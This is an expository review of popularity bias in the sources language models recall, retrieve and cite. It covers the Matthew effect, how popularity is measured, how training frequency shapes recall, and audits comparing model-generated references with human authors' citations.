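# Popularity bias in the sources language models use and cite

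## What popularity bias is and how it is measured

Popularity bias is a tendency to pick well-known items more often than their relevance or quality warrants. Researchers have studied it for years in recommender systems, the software behind film and shopping suggestions. Language models also show it when users ask for sources, tending to pick highly cited papers, famous court cases, long-established software libraries and large websites. How far this preference counts as a bias depends on what the model is compared with, and some studies that seem to contradict each other used different comparisons.

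Suppose a user asks a language model for five papers on dating glacial moraines by the size of the lichens growing on them. The best paper for the user's region is a two-year-old recalibration with a dozen citations, while a famous review of dating methods has three paragraphs on lichens. The review can displace the recalibration at several points in the model's selection of papers.

The first is recall, where the model may answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. That depends heavily on training frequency, meaning how often a fact, document or name appears in the model's training text. The review may have appeared there thousands of times, in reference lists and lecture notes, while the recalibration may have appeared twice, or never if it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training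 data contain little or nothing. A model that learned little about the right paper may also produce a fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist.

The recalibration could still work if the model searches. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's input. A search agent is a model that decides for itself when to search, what to type and which results to read. Models differ widely in how readily they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

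An agent that searches for the review by name, because that is the name it knows, will mostly get back pages about the review. The retriever then ranks the documents. A lexical retriever, such as the widely used BM25, ranks them by the words they share with the query, while a dense retriever ranks them by the similarity of learned numerical representations of query and text. Either may rank the review above the recalibration.

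Last, the model chooses which sources to cite, and it leaves out most of what it found. ChatGPT consults 26 pages per question on average and cites 3, according to *What Drives AI Citations* (2026). It cites 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. A source preference, a tendency to favour information because of the outlet, journal or seller named on it, can add to the famous source's lead at this stage. If the review is 1.5 times as likely as the recalibration to survive each of the three stages (the query, the ranking and the final choice), it is more than three times as likely to reach the answer, because these advantages multiply.

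### The head, the long tail and the Matthew effect

In almost any category, a few items, called the head, get very many mentions, and the rest, called the long tail, get very few each. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reviewed research on what models know about the tail and found no agreed definition of it. They treat rarity in the training text as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and sort the tail by language, culture, specialist field and time. The tail includes events after a model's knowledge cutoff, so even front-page news can be in the tail for that model.

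Part of this unevenness comes from the Matthew effect, in which well-cited work attracts further citations because it is already well cited. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly remarked that famous scientists got too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. The term now applies to papers as well as people.

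Merton thought the effect had some benefit. It treats junior scientists unfairly, but a well-known name also helps a new finding get noticed. This matters because a chemist reads only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals.

Eight years later, Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. Suppose there are 1,000 urns, each with one red ball and one black. Drawing a red ball counts as a success, and the ball goes back with another red one before the next draw. Drawing a black ball ends the draws from that urn. After *n* successes, the chance of one more is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so each success makes the next more likely. About 500 urns end with no successes and about 167 with exactly one. The expected number with at least *n* successes is 1,000/(*n* + 1), so about 100 urns have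 nine or more and about 10 have ninety-nine or more.

Price noted that in Merton's verse the poor also lose what they have, whereas in this scheme failure brings no further loss, because nobody records when a paper goes uncited.

The urns all started out the same, and luck alone produced a head and a long tail. Real papers do differ in merit, but a lopsided distribution of citations doesn't prove that the most cited papers are proportionately better.

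### Popularity, relevance, quality and authority

A source is relevant if it bears on the question, good if the work in it is sound, and authoritative if it has the standing to settle the matter. Popularity is a separate property, though popular sources often have these other properties too.

The gap between popularity and authority is clearest in law. A ruling that an appeals court issued last week can bind every lower court in its territory before anyone has cited it, while a famous older case on the same point may no longer be good law. On the web, a forum with a hundred million visitors is not an authority on drug dosages. Many obscure sites are trustworthy, and *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a method for finding them. Merton used the image of the "41st chair" to show that quality can also go unrecognized, since the French Academy had only forty seats and Descartes, Molière and Proust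 never held one.

Still, popularity carries information. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) observe in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that some products sell more because they are better or cheaper, and that recommending bestsellers is common offline. They criticize much of the research for assuming that a focus on popular items is harmful without asking at what point it becomes harmful, or for whom.

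Using less popular sites does not guarantee using better ones, so measuring popularity alone can be misleading. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with two Google products that write answers: Gemini, its chatbot, and AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. Both retrieved popular websites significantly less often than ordinary search did, but they were also significantly less likely to cite government and educational institutions.

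### What stands in for popularity

Nobody can observe how well known a source is, so researchers count something else.

The most direct way to measure how popular something is for a language model is to count its mentions in the training data. Most developers keep those data private, so many studies use Wikipedia page views instead. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this substitute in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using the OLMo models, whose developers publish the whole training corpus. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared the counts with page views. The average rank correlation was about 0.76, where 1 would mean identical orderings, but it fell to 0.10 among the least-mentioned items.

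The higher figure probably overstates how well page views measure popularity. The sample for each type consisted of the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned of 5,000 items, and very famous items are easy to tell from very obscure ones. The lower figure is probably too low, since any correlation shrinks within a narrow band. But the correlation was 0.41 among the most-mentioned items, which also form a narrow band. So page views separate the head from the tail fairly well but order the tail poorly, and the recalibration occurs in the tail.

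Mention counts can be inaccurate because names are ambiguous. Wikidata, the database from which the team drew its names, lists "us" as an alias of the United States, so a simple count would include the pronoun as a mention of the country. The team used another language model to filter out such aliases. Mention counts also don't distinguish between recommendations, passing mentions and warnings.

Citation counts are the usual measure of a paper's popularity. They favour older papers, since a recent one has had little time to collect citations. They also depend on the size of the field, so a dozen citations may be many for a paper on lichens but few for one on machine learning. People cite to persuade as well as to acknowledge, and they sometimes stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted.

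The common measure of a website's popularity is its Tranco rank, its place in a public ranking where 1 is the most popular. Tranco's *Methodology* describes how the ranking merges five others over 30 days. A site gets one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The five rankings measure different things. Google's Chrome list reflects page loads by users who share their data. Three others use DNS traffic, the lookups that turn a domain name into a network address, some of which are automated. The fifth, Majestic, counts links from other sites, not visits.

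Website popularity rankings can also be inaccurate. *Toppling Top Lists* (Ruth, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared such rankings with server logs from the network company Cloudflare and found that most captured the popular web poorly, while Chrome's did best. The paper tested an older version of Tranco. In August 2023 Tranco dropped the discontinued Alexa list and added Chrome's and Cloudflare's, which should have improved its accuracy. The change also means that studies using Tranco before and after that date measured popularity differently.

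A more basic limit is that Tranco ranks "pay-level" domains, roughly the part of a web address that somebody registers and pays for, so every page on a site shares one rank. If the lichen recalibration is on a giant publisher's website, an audit by Tranco rank will count it as a popular source, although hardly anybody has read it.

### Why the baseline decides the result

Klimashevskaia and colleagues found no single definition of popularity bias in the 123 papers they reviewed. Some researchers see a bias only when a system recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". Others call any emphasis on popular items a bias. A system that recommends items exactly in proportion to their popularity is biased only under the second definition.

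In an invented example, an AI search product retrieves 20 pages for the lichen question and cites 5 of them. An auditor counts how many of the retrieved pages and how many of the cited pages belong to the 1,000 most popular sites, then does the same for Google's first ten results and for five pages picked by a specialist.

| List | Pages | On a top-1,000 site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the AI product | 20 | 2 | 10% |
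| Cited by the AI product | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Google's first ten | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Specialist's choice | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Against the pages it had retrieved, the product favoured popular sites by two to one. Against Google it avoided them, by the same factor, and against the specialist it shows no lean at all. Each statement is true of the same five citations. (With lists this short a single page can swing the result, which is why real audits use hundreds or thousands of questions.)

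The choice of statistic can reverse the result again. Suppose the five sites the AI product cites rank 300, 2,000, 4,000, 9,000 and 60,000, and the six Google results outside the top 1,000 all rank beyond 50,000. The AI product then appears less biased toward popular sites than Google by the share of sites in the top 1,000. It appears more biased by median rank, which is 4,000 for the AI product and beyond 50,000 for Google.

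Real audits conflict in a similar way. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 34% of the domains in AI Overviews were among the 1,000 most visited sites, compared with 38% for ordinary Google results. But Amani and colleagues studied how agents turn search results into answers and found strong preferences for popular URLs.

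Popularity bias can also be measured against each user's own preferences. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, grouped the users in a film dataset by their interest in popular titles and found that many algorithms recommended popular films even to users who preferred obscure ones. By that standard, a famous review article might be a good recommendation for a first-year student but a poor one for a doctoral student who read it years ago.

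Chance is another possible baseline, but scores measured against it can depend on how the wrong options are chosen. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions and measured how often they chose one of the two most popular options. Random guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model, scored 49.9% when the wrong options were drawn at random and 66% when every wrong option was more famous than the right one.

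That result, and the correlation of −0.89 the paper reports between being right and the popularity of the chosen option, may overstate the pull towards fame. In the second condition the right answer is always the least famous, so every mistake is a more popular choice, and even random guessing would produce a negative correlation. Comparing accuracy between the conditions is a cleaner test, because the questions and right answers stay the same. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy barely changed, from 31.2% to 31.1%. The larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, which is better evidence that famous wrong answers lower accuracy somewhat.

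### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

People favoured famous sources long before language models existed. A model that learned from their writing could reproduce that skew or amplify it, and only amplifying it adds to the problem. Klimashevskaia and colleagues separate the "natural bias" in the data from how much the system reinforces it. They cite a large field test at a North American retailer where recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so overall diversity fell.

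Telling reproduction from amplification is hard because the training data do not supply one obvious figure for comparison. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the share of women in generated pictures of 62 occupations with the share in the training pictures. In their example, women appeared in 25% of the training images for "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones. Across occupations, the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, seemed to move the share of women 12.57 percentage points further from an even split.

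Much of this came from how people write captions. They often specify "female mechanic" but less often "male mechanic", while the researchers' prompts mentioned no gender. When captions said "engineer" without mentioning gender, only 10% of the images showed women, the same as in the output. When the team compared the output only with gender-neutral captions worded much like the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.35 points.

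Comparing a model's reading suggestions with raw mention counts is misleading in the same way. A request for "five papers on X" resembles the recommendation lists in the training text more than it resembles the text as a whole, and those lists presumably favor popular works more heavily. For scholarly references, a closer baseline is the set of works that human authors cited at the same places in the same papers. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) used this baseline in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* and found that the models' references were still more highly cited.

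## How repetition in training data becomes recall

A language model learns by predicting the next token in passages of text. At each training step, software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next tokens in a batch of passages slightly more probable. If thousands of passages name the same review after the words "lichen dating", that name becomes a likely answer to a question about lichen dating. A single passage changes the probability only a little, and later training on unrelated text partly undoes the change. Recall therefore depends on whether a fact reappears before the model has lost the gain from its last appearance.

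### How a fact accumulates or fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both the gains and the losses. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), adding passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, that could not have appeared in the earlier training data. They added some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of sentences about the invented facts.

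Each exposure raised those probabilities almost at once. They then fell until the next exposure, quickly at first and more slowly later. In the 7-billion-parameter model, midway through its training, each tenfold increase in the amount of text since the last exposure erased about 25% of the original gain after word-for-word repetition and about 21% after paraphrases. By extrapolating this trend, the team estimated that the gain would disappear after roughly 100 billion tokens of other text.

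This led them to propose a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between appearances at which a model can still learn a fact. If the fact reappears sooner, each gain adds to what remains of the earlier ones, until the fact is probable enough for the model to give it as an answer. If it reappears later, the model starts from nothing every time, however long the training lasts. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, a threshold of 100 billion tokens would require about 15 evenly spaced appearances, which the famous lichen review easily exceeds but a recalibration mentioned only twice does not reach.

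The figure of 100 billion tokens is much less certain than the mechanism. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the estimate extrapolates to about sixteen times that range. Estimates for the same model under other conditions ranged from about 70 billion tokens to over a trillion, and fell to a few billion when the team cut the batch size to a sixteenth. The team cautions that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and will vary between facts. They also measured only probabilities, not whether the models would write the facts out.

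The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a model gained no more per exposure later in training than it had earlier. More training text seems to help mainly because facts can recur more often in it. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase but faster forgetting, so recall ended up at a similar level with both. A famous paper is repeated in both ways, with the same entry in thousands of reference lists and differently worded descriptions in the articles that discuss it.

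Rarity also affects what a model produces when it hasn't learned the answer. Training rewards probable text, so a generic guess can score better than a correct but rare answer. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that describes someone born in 18th-century France as a peasant, because most people there were peasants. For a reference, the equivalent guess is a common surname in the field, a plausible title and a leading journal. Badhe and colleagues add that the usual methods for choosing each output token discard improbable candidates, which can remove a rare name that the model has learned only weakly.

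### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) produced the founding result on real facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text with an entity linker, software that matches names in a text to database entries, so that different names for the same thing were counted together.

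The document counts were noisy. The team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and 33% of those documents contained enough to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. The counts still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when the count was about 10 and over 55% when it was about 10,000.

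The name in the question and the name in the answer, such as Dante and Florence, had to appear together in the training documents. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number of documents about either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. By the same logic, an author's fame should not help a model recall a paper that few documents mention.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that human annotators were most accurate on the rarest facts. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result is better evidence against the questions being badly worded than against rare facts being harder to remember.

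A retraining experiment tested more directly whether relevant documents in the training data improve a model's answers. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4 in all, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few to begin with, so accuracy on those had little room to fall.

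The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training would lower accuracy on those questions too. Comparing them with questions of the same frequency whose documents had been kept would have separated the effect of deletion from that of shorter training. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop concentrated in the questions that had lost the most documents.

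Larger models did better on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but accuracy rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup>. Both figures are thousands or millions of times the size of BLOOM, the largest model in the trend. More text of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help much, because largely the same facts were common or rare in five separately collected corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

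Retrieval did more to weaken the dependence on frequency. When models were given the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the pattern reversed and accuracy was highest on the rarest facts. When they were given three paragraphs retrieved by BM25 instead, accuracy improved at every frequency and most on rare facts, even though BM25 was somewhat worse at finding relevant paragraphs for those facts.

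### What current models can recall

BLOOM dates from 2022, and frontier models now store far more of the facts that appear rarely in training data. The newer evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall when asked.

Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly.

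Some of that difference comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if it passed all four recall questions. The comparison between rare and popular facts is safer, because both groups faced the same tests. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with page views as the measure of popularity:

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth | Gap in points |
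|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

The product of the first two rows is the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored and could directly recall, about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. Most of that gap arises at recall. Small models still fail to store many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store 23%.

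So a frontier model may have stored the lichen recalibration and still name only the review, because the question "what should I read on lichen dating?" doesn't resemble the passage where the recalibration appeared. Letting the model reason before it answers could help. But Calderon and colleagues point out that even the rarer facts on Wikipedia are relatively prominent, and a paper with a dozen citations may be much more obscure.

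Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested more obscure facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, including 345 that ask for a computer scientist's subfield plus one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. In the hardest tier, the best models scored only about 22–28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky or half-informed guesses. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably identify researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

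Across open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. If that is right, better training methods have done little to help models remember rare facts, and most of the improvement has come from building larger models.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Li's results. First, Li sorted the questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong, which strengthens the link with model size. Second, refusals count as failures. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li thinks the drop reflects more caution rather than less knowledge.

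Li used GPT-5 to write some of the test's questions and asked for specific levels of difficulty, but about 82% of its candidates landed in the two easiest tiers whatever level Li requested. A user who asks a model to name "lesser-known papers" from memory may well get mostly well-known ones.

Repetition also affects which things a model treats as famous. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo models which of two items was more popular, over many pairs, and turned the answers into rankings. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.80 with how often the items were mentioned in its training data, slightly higher than the correlation between page views and mentions. Among the least-mentioned items, where page views are a poor guide, the model's correlation was still 0.31. The team concludes that training frequency shapes these judgments more than real-world popularity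 does. The published correlations only partly support this, because they compare the model's rankings with mention counts but not with page views.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

Frequency in the training data predicts recall well on average but less well for any particular fact. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) investigated why by training 12 small models on Wikipedia and recording every training step at which each person, place or organization came up. Their records include indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, which a search for names would miss.

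A 1-billion-parameter model, tested every 20,000 training steps, generally learned frequent facts better than rare ones, but it also forgot more of the frequent ones. It learned 8% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together in only one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together in more than a thousand passages.

Timing was one likely factor. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the weight updates were smallest then. Learning of facts about countries peaked in that interval, while learning of facts about religion peaked in the one before. Facts learned late have had less time to fade, which would fit Chang and colleagues' account, but Gottesman and colleagues didn't test this by moving facts to different points in training.

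Whether a passage names Donald Trump or refers to him as "the 47th president" may also matter. Among facts with more than a thousand passages, those the model got right had more passages that named both subject and answer. Among the rarest facts, every passage named both, so wording can't explain why the model got some right and others wrong. This too is only a correlation, and the team suggests testing it by replacing indirect mentions with names. If the effect is real, a model learns less about a paper from an article that cites it only as "the standard review" than from one that gives its title.

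Increasing model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts with at least 100 training passages but made little difference for rarer facts. Calderon and colleagues' strong results on rare facts come from much larger models.

When the prompt stated a false answer, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked the question, the model was also less likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in training. That could matter when a retrieved document contradicts a widely repeated claim.

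When a subject is well known, a model is more likely to answer correctly, but also more likely to give a wrong answer based on something it associates with the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), correct answers rose from 5% for the least-viewed subjects to 52% for the most-viewed, and wrong answers of this kind rose from 1% to 14%.

### From facts to references

A model can learn some of the facts in a reference without learning the others. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated. An extended study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), analyses the same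 references in more detail.

OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for training frequency. The similarity between each generated reference and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, rose with the logarithm of the paper's citations. For 81 references to real papers, the fitted line is:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

A tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20 to the similarity (0.088 × ln 10). The fitted line gives a similarity of 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citations account for 56% of the variation in similarity.

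Niimi also identifies two citation thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a separate S-shaped curve, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from inventing details to remembering them. The second is 1,248 citations, beyond which, according to Niimi, GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost verbatim. The shorter paper rounds these thresholds to 100 and 1,000.

The upper threshold is too low. It is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, and the fitted line predicts a similarity of only 0.76 there. Niimi's own examples include badly garbled references to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last, the model turned a well-known paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which doesn't exist. Niimi suggests that the model blended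 several famous papers with similar titles and authors.

Some details of a reference also seem to become accurate at lower citation counts than others. Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that. Niimi attributes this to lectures, blogs and the body text of articles, which often mention a title or first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. This is consistent with repetition being important, but the result for titles partly follows from the method, because Niimi decided whether a paper existed mainly by matching its title.

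Publication years showed almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi thinks the model guesses a year that suits the topic. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as the sample year in its template. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the correct entries, GPT-4.1 dated an older paper to 2023.

These data also make it hard to tell how much a paper's fame protects against fabrication. Niimi split the 100 references at the median citation count and scored each from 0 for fabricated to 2 for fully correct. The high-citation half averaged 1.245 and the low-citation half 0.725. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 17 fabrications presumably fell in the low-citation half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

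The sample is small and covers one model and one field, so larger audits of generated references give better estimates of error rates. Citation counts are also an especially rough proxy for how often recent papers appeared in the training data. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and a paper from early 2024 could have received most of its citations during those months.

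## Scholarly references written from memory

*Galactica* (2022), which describes a family of models that Meta trained mostly on scientific papers, includes an early measurement of popularity bias in references. The developers took 1,869 passages from papers held out of training, cut each one off just before a citation, and had the models name the cited paper. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, named the right paper 7.1% of the time, and the largest, with 120 billion, did so 36.6% of the time. A lexical retriever searching the same literature found the right paper for 5.3% of the passages, and a dense retriever trained for the task found it for 8.2%.

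To measure popularity, the developers counted how often each correct paper and each predicted paper appeared in the training corpus. They then compared the two sets of counts using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

D is the widest gap between F(x), the share of correct papers that appear at most x times, and G(x), the same share for predicted papers. The small models named popular papers too often, and D shrank as the models grew.

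Some of that shrinkage is automatic, because every correct prediction adds the same count to both sides of the comparison, and the largest model was right five times as often as the smallest. A model can also have a small D and still be wrong often. The largest model was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and its D would still be zero if its wrong answers were exactly as popular as the right ones.

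### Comparing chatbots with human authors

Galactica was a specialist model, and tests of general-purpose chatbots found a large gap. Algaba and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences, all posted after its knowledge cutoff. They gave it each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the citations, and asked for a reference for each number. Over five runs, about 64% of the references matched a real paper. Among these, the median reference had 1,326 more citations than the median reference chosen by the human authors.

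The citation gap remained when the team compared references from the same period, so the model does not seem to name highly cited papers only because it names older ones. The gap was widest for papers from 1988 or earlier and from 2010 onwards. It also remained among references with similar title lengths, the same number of authors or the same venue. The team made these comparisons one at a time, so a combination of factors could still explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because it exceeds a thousand citations.

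GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias but fabricated fewer references: about 73% of GPT-4o's references existed, and about 90% of Claude's. The 166 papers were in these newer models' training data, which may have helped. GPT-4 had never seen the papers, so it can't have copied their reference lists, and only about 17% of its references appeared anywhere in the corresponding paper.

The result might not have carried over to other subjects, because machine learning is a young field with a few very highly cited papers. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, the follow-up by Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), covered fields from medicine to philosophy. The team sampled 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021 and gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each. They asked for as many references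 as each paper had, 274,951 in total. GPT-4o produced 274,497, of which 116,939, or 43%, matched a database record.

About 90% of those real references were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate for the human authors' references. Papers were ranked within their field and year, so neither their age nor the size of their field can explain the skew toward highly cited work.

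The famous papers were at least on topic. The team used numerical representations of text to compare each reference's title with the source paper's title and abstract. GPT-4o's references scored about as well as the human ones, and references taken from a random paper in the same field scored clearly lower. This score can show that a famous review is about lichen dating, but not whether it is the best source for a particular claim. Fabricated references even scored slightly higher than real ones, presumably because a model can make up a title to fit the abstract.

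Nearly 29% of GPT-4o's real references came up for more than one source paper. The ten journals it cited most included *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation*, while the human authors' top ten included *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that does not select papers for importance.

### Citing to agree and citing to disagree

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Citing Less Critically* that the bias also depends on why a paper is cited. They used 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025, all of which appeared after the training cutoffs of the six models they studied. They removed the 63,944 sentences that contained citations and asked the models to write a replacement for each, naming the same number of papers. The models saw the sentences before and after the missing one, the section heading, and the citing paper's title, venue and year.

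Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each human and generated sentence by its purpose. In a supporting citation, the cited work backs up the paper's claims or methods. In a contrasting one, it is a rival method or a finding the paper disputes. Everything else counts as mentioning. The human authors cited quite different work for each purpose:

| Purpose | Share of human citations | Citations received by the cited work | Age of the cited work |
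|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 583 | 2.93 years |
| Contrasting | 19% | 322 | 2.25 years |
| Mentioning | 60% | 670 | 3.07 years |

For each paper, Liu and colleagues compared the model's references with the human ones that served the same purpose. Across the six models, the generated references were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the human ones. The gap was widest for supporting citations in every model, reaching 4.45 times for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.59 times for GPT-5.1. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose papers cited 0.88 and 0.78 times as often as the humans' choices.

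The models' references were older than the human ones mainly for contrasting citations, where the gap was 1.6 to 3.3 years. The paper's abstract says that contrasting citations amplify the preference for both popular and older work, but the results support this claim only for age.

The age gap arises partly because authors in this field often contrast their work with a competing paper from the previous year, which a model may never have seen. When Liu and colleagues left out cited works from 2024 onwards, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They are less sure why popularity peaks for supporting citations. One possibility they raise is that the training text mentions highly cited papers more often in approving contexts.

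The models also wrote fewer critical sentences. Contrasting citations made up 11–17% of their output, compared with 19% for the human authors. When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was contrasting only 35–51% of the time and supporting 12.5–31% of the time. The reverse change, from supporting to contrasting, was much rarer, at 3.6–7.6%.

A model that can't see the original sentence will sometimes misjudge its purpose, but the human authors wrote supporting and contrasting citations about equally often, so unbiased guessing should produce similar numbers of errors in each direction. Giving GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract for a sample of 600 sentences left its share of contrasting citations at 10–11%, compared with a third of the original sentences. Three human annotators saw the same shift away from contrasting citations in a smaller sample, so it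 does not come only from the labelling model.

Language models write fewer contrasting sentences than human authors do, which probably adds to the popularity bias. Human authors cite their newest and least-cited sources in these sentences, so a model that writes fewer of them has fewer occasions to cite such work.

### Famous strangers instead of colleagues

Human authors have their own bias, towards citing people they know. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linked by joint publications, and counted the steps between each paper's authors and the authors it cited. The average was 3.40 steps for human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models'. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7–10% of cases, while the models cited those same people in 0.5–1.6%.

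These distances cover only the citations for which the network contained a path, about 26% of the human ones and 14–25% of the models'. The prompt also didn't name the paper's authors, and the papers were new to the models, so the models had little way of knowing whose colleagues to cite. The larger study by Algaba and colleagues did give GPT-4o the authors' names, and GPT-4o still cited their work less than they did themselves. This makes the difference more likely to be real, although the prompt may account for much of its size in the newer study.

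A researcher who takes a model's suggestions may therefore find work from outside their own circle. But the suggested papers are better known on average, so an unknown group working on the same problem doesn't necessarily benefit.

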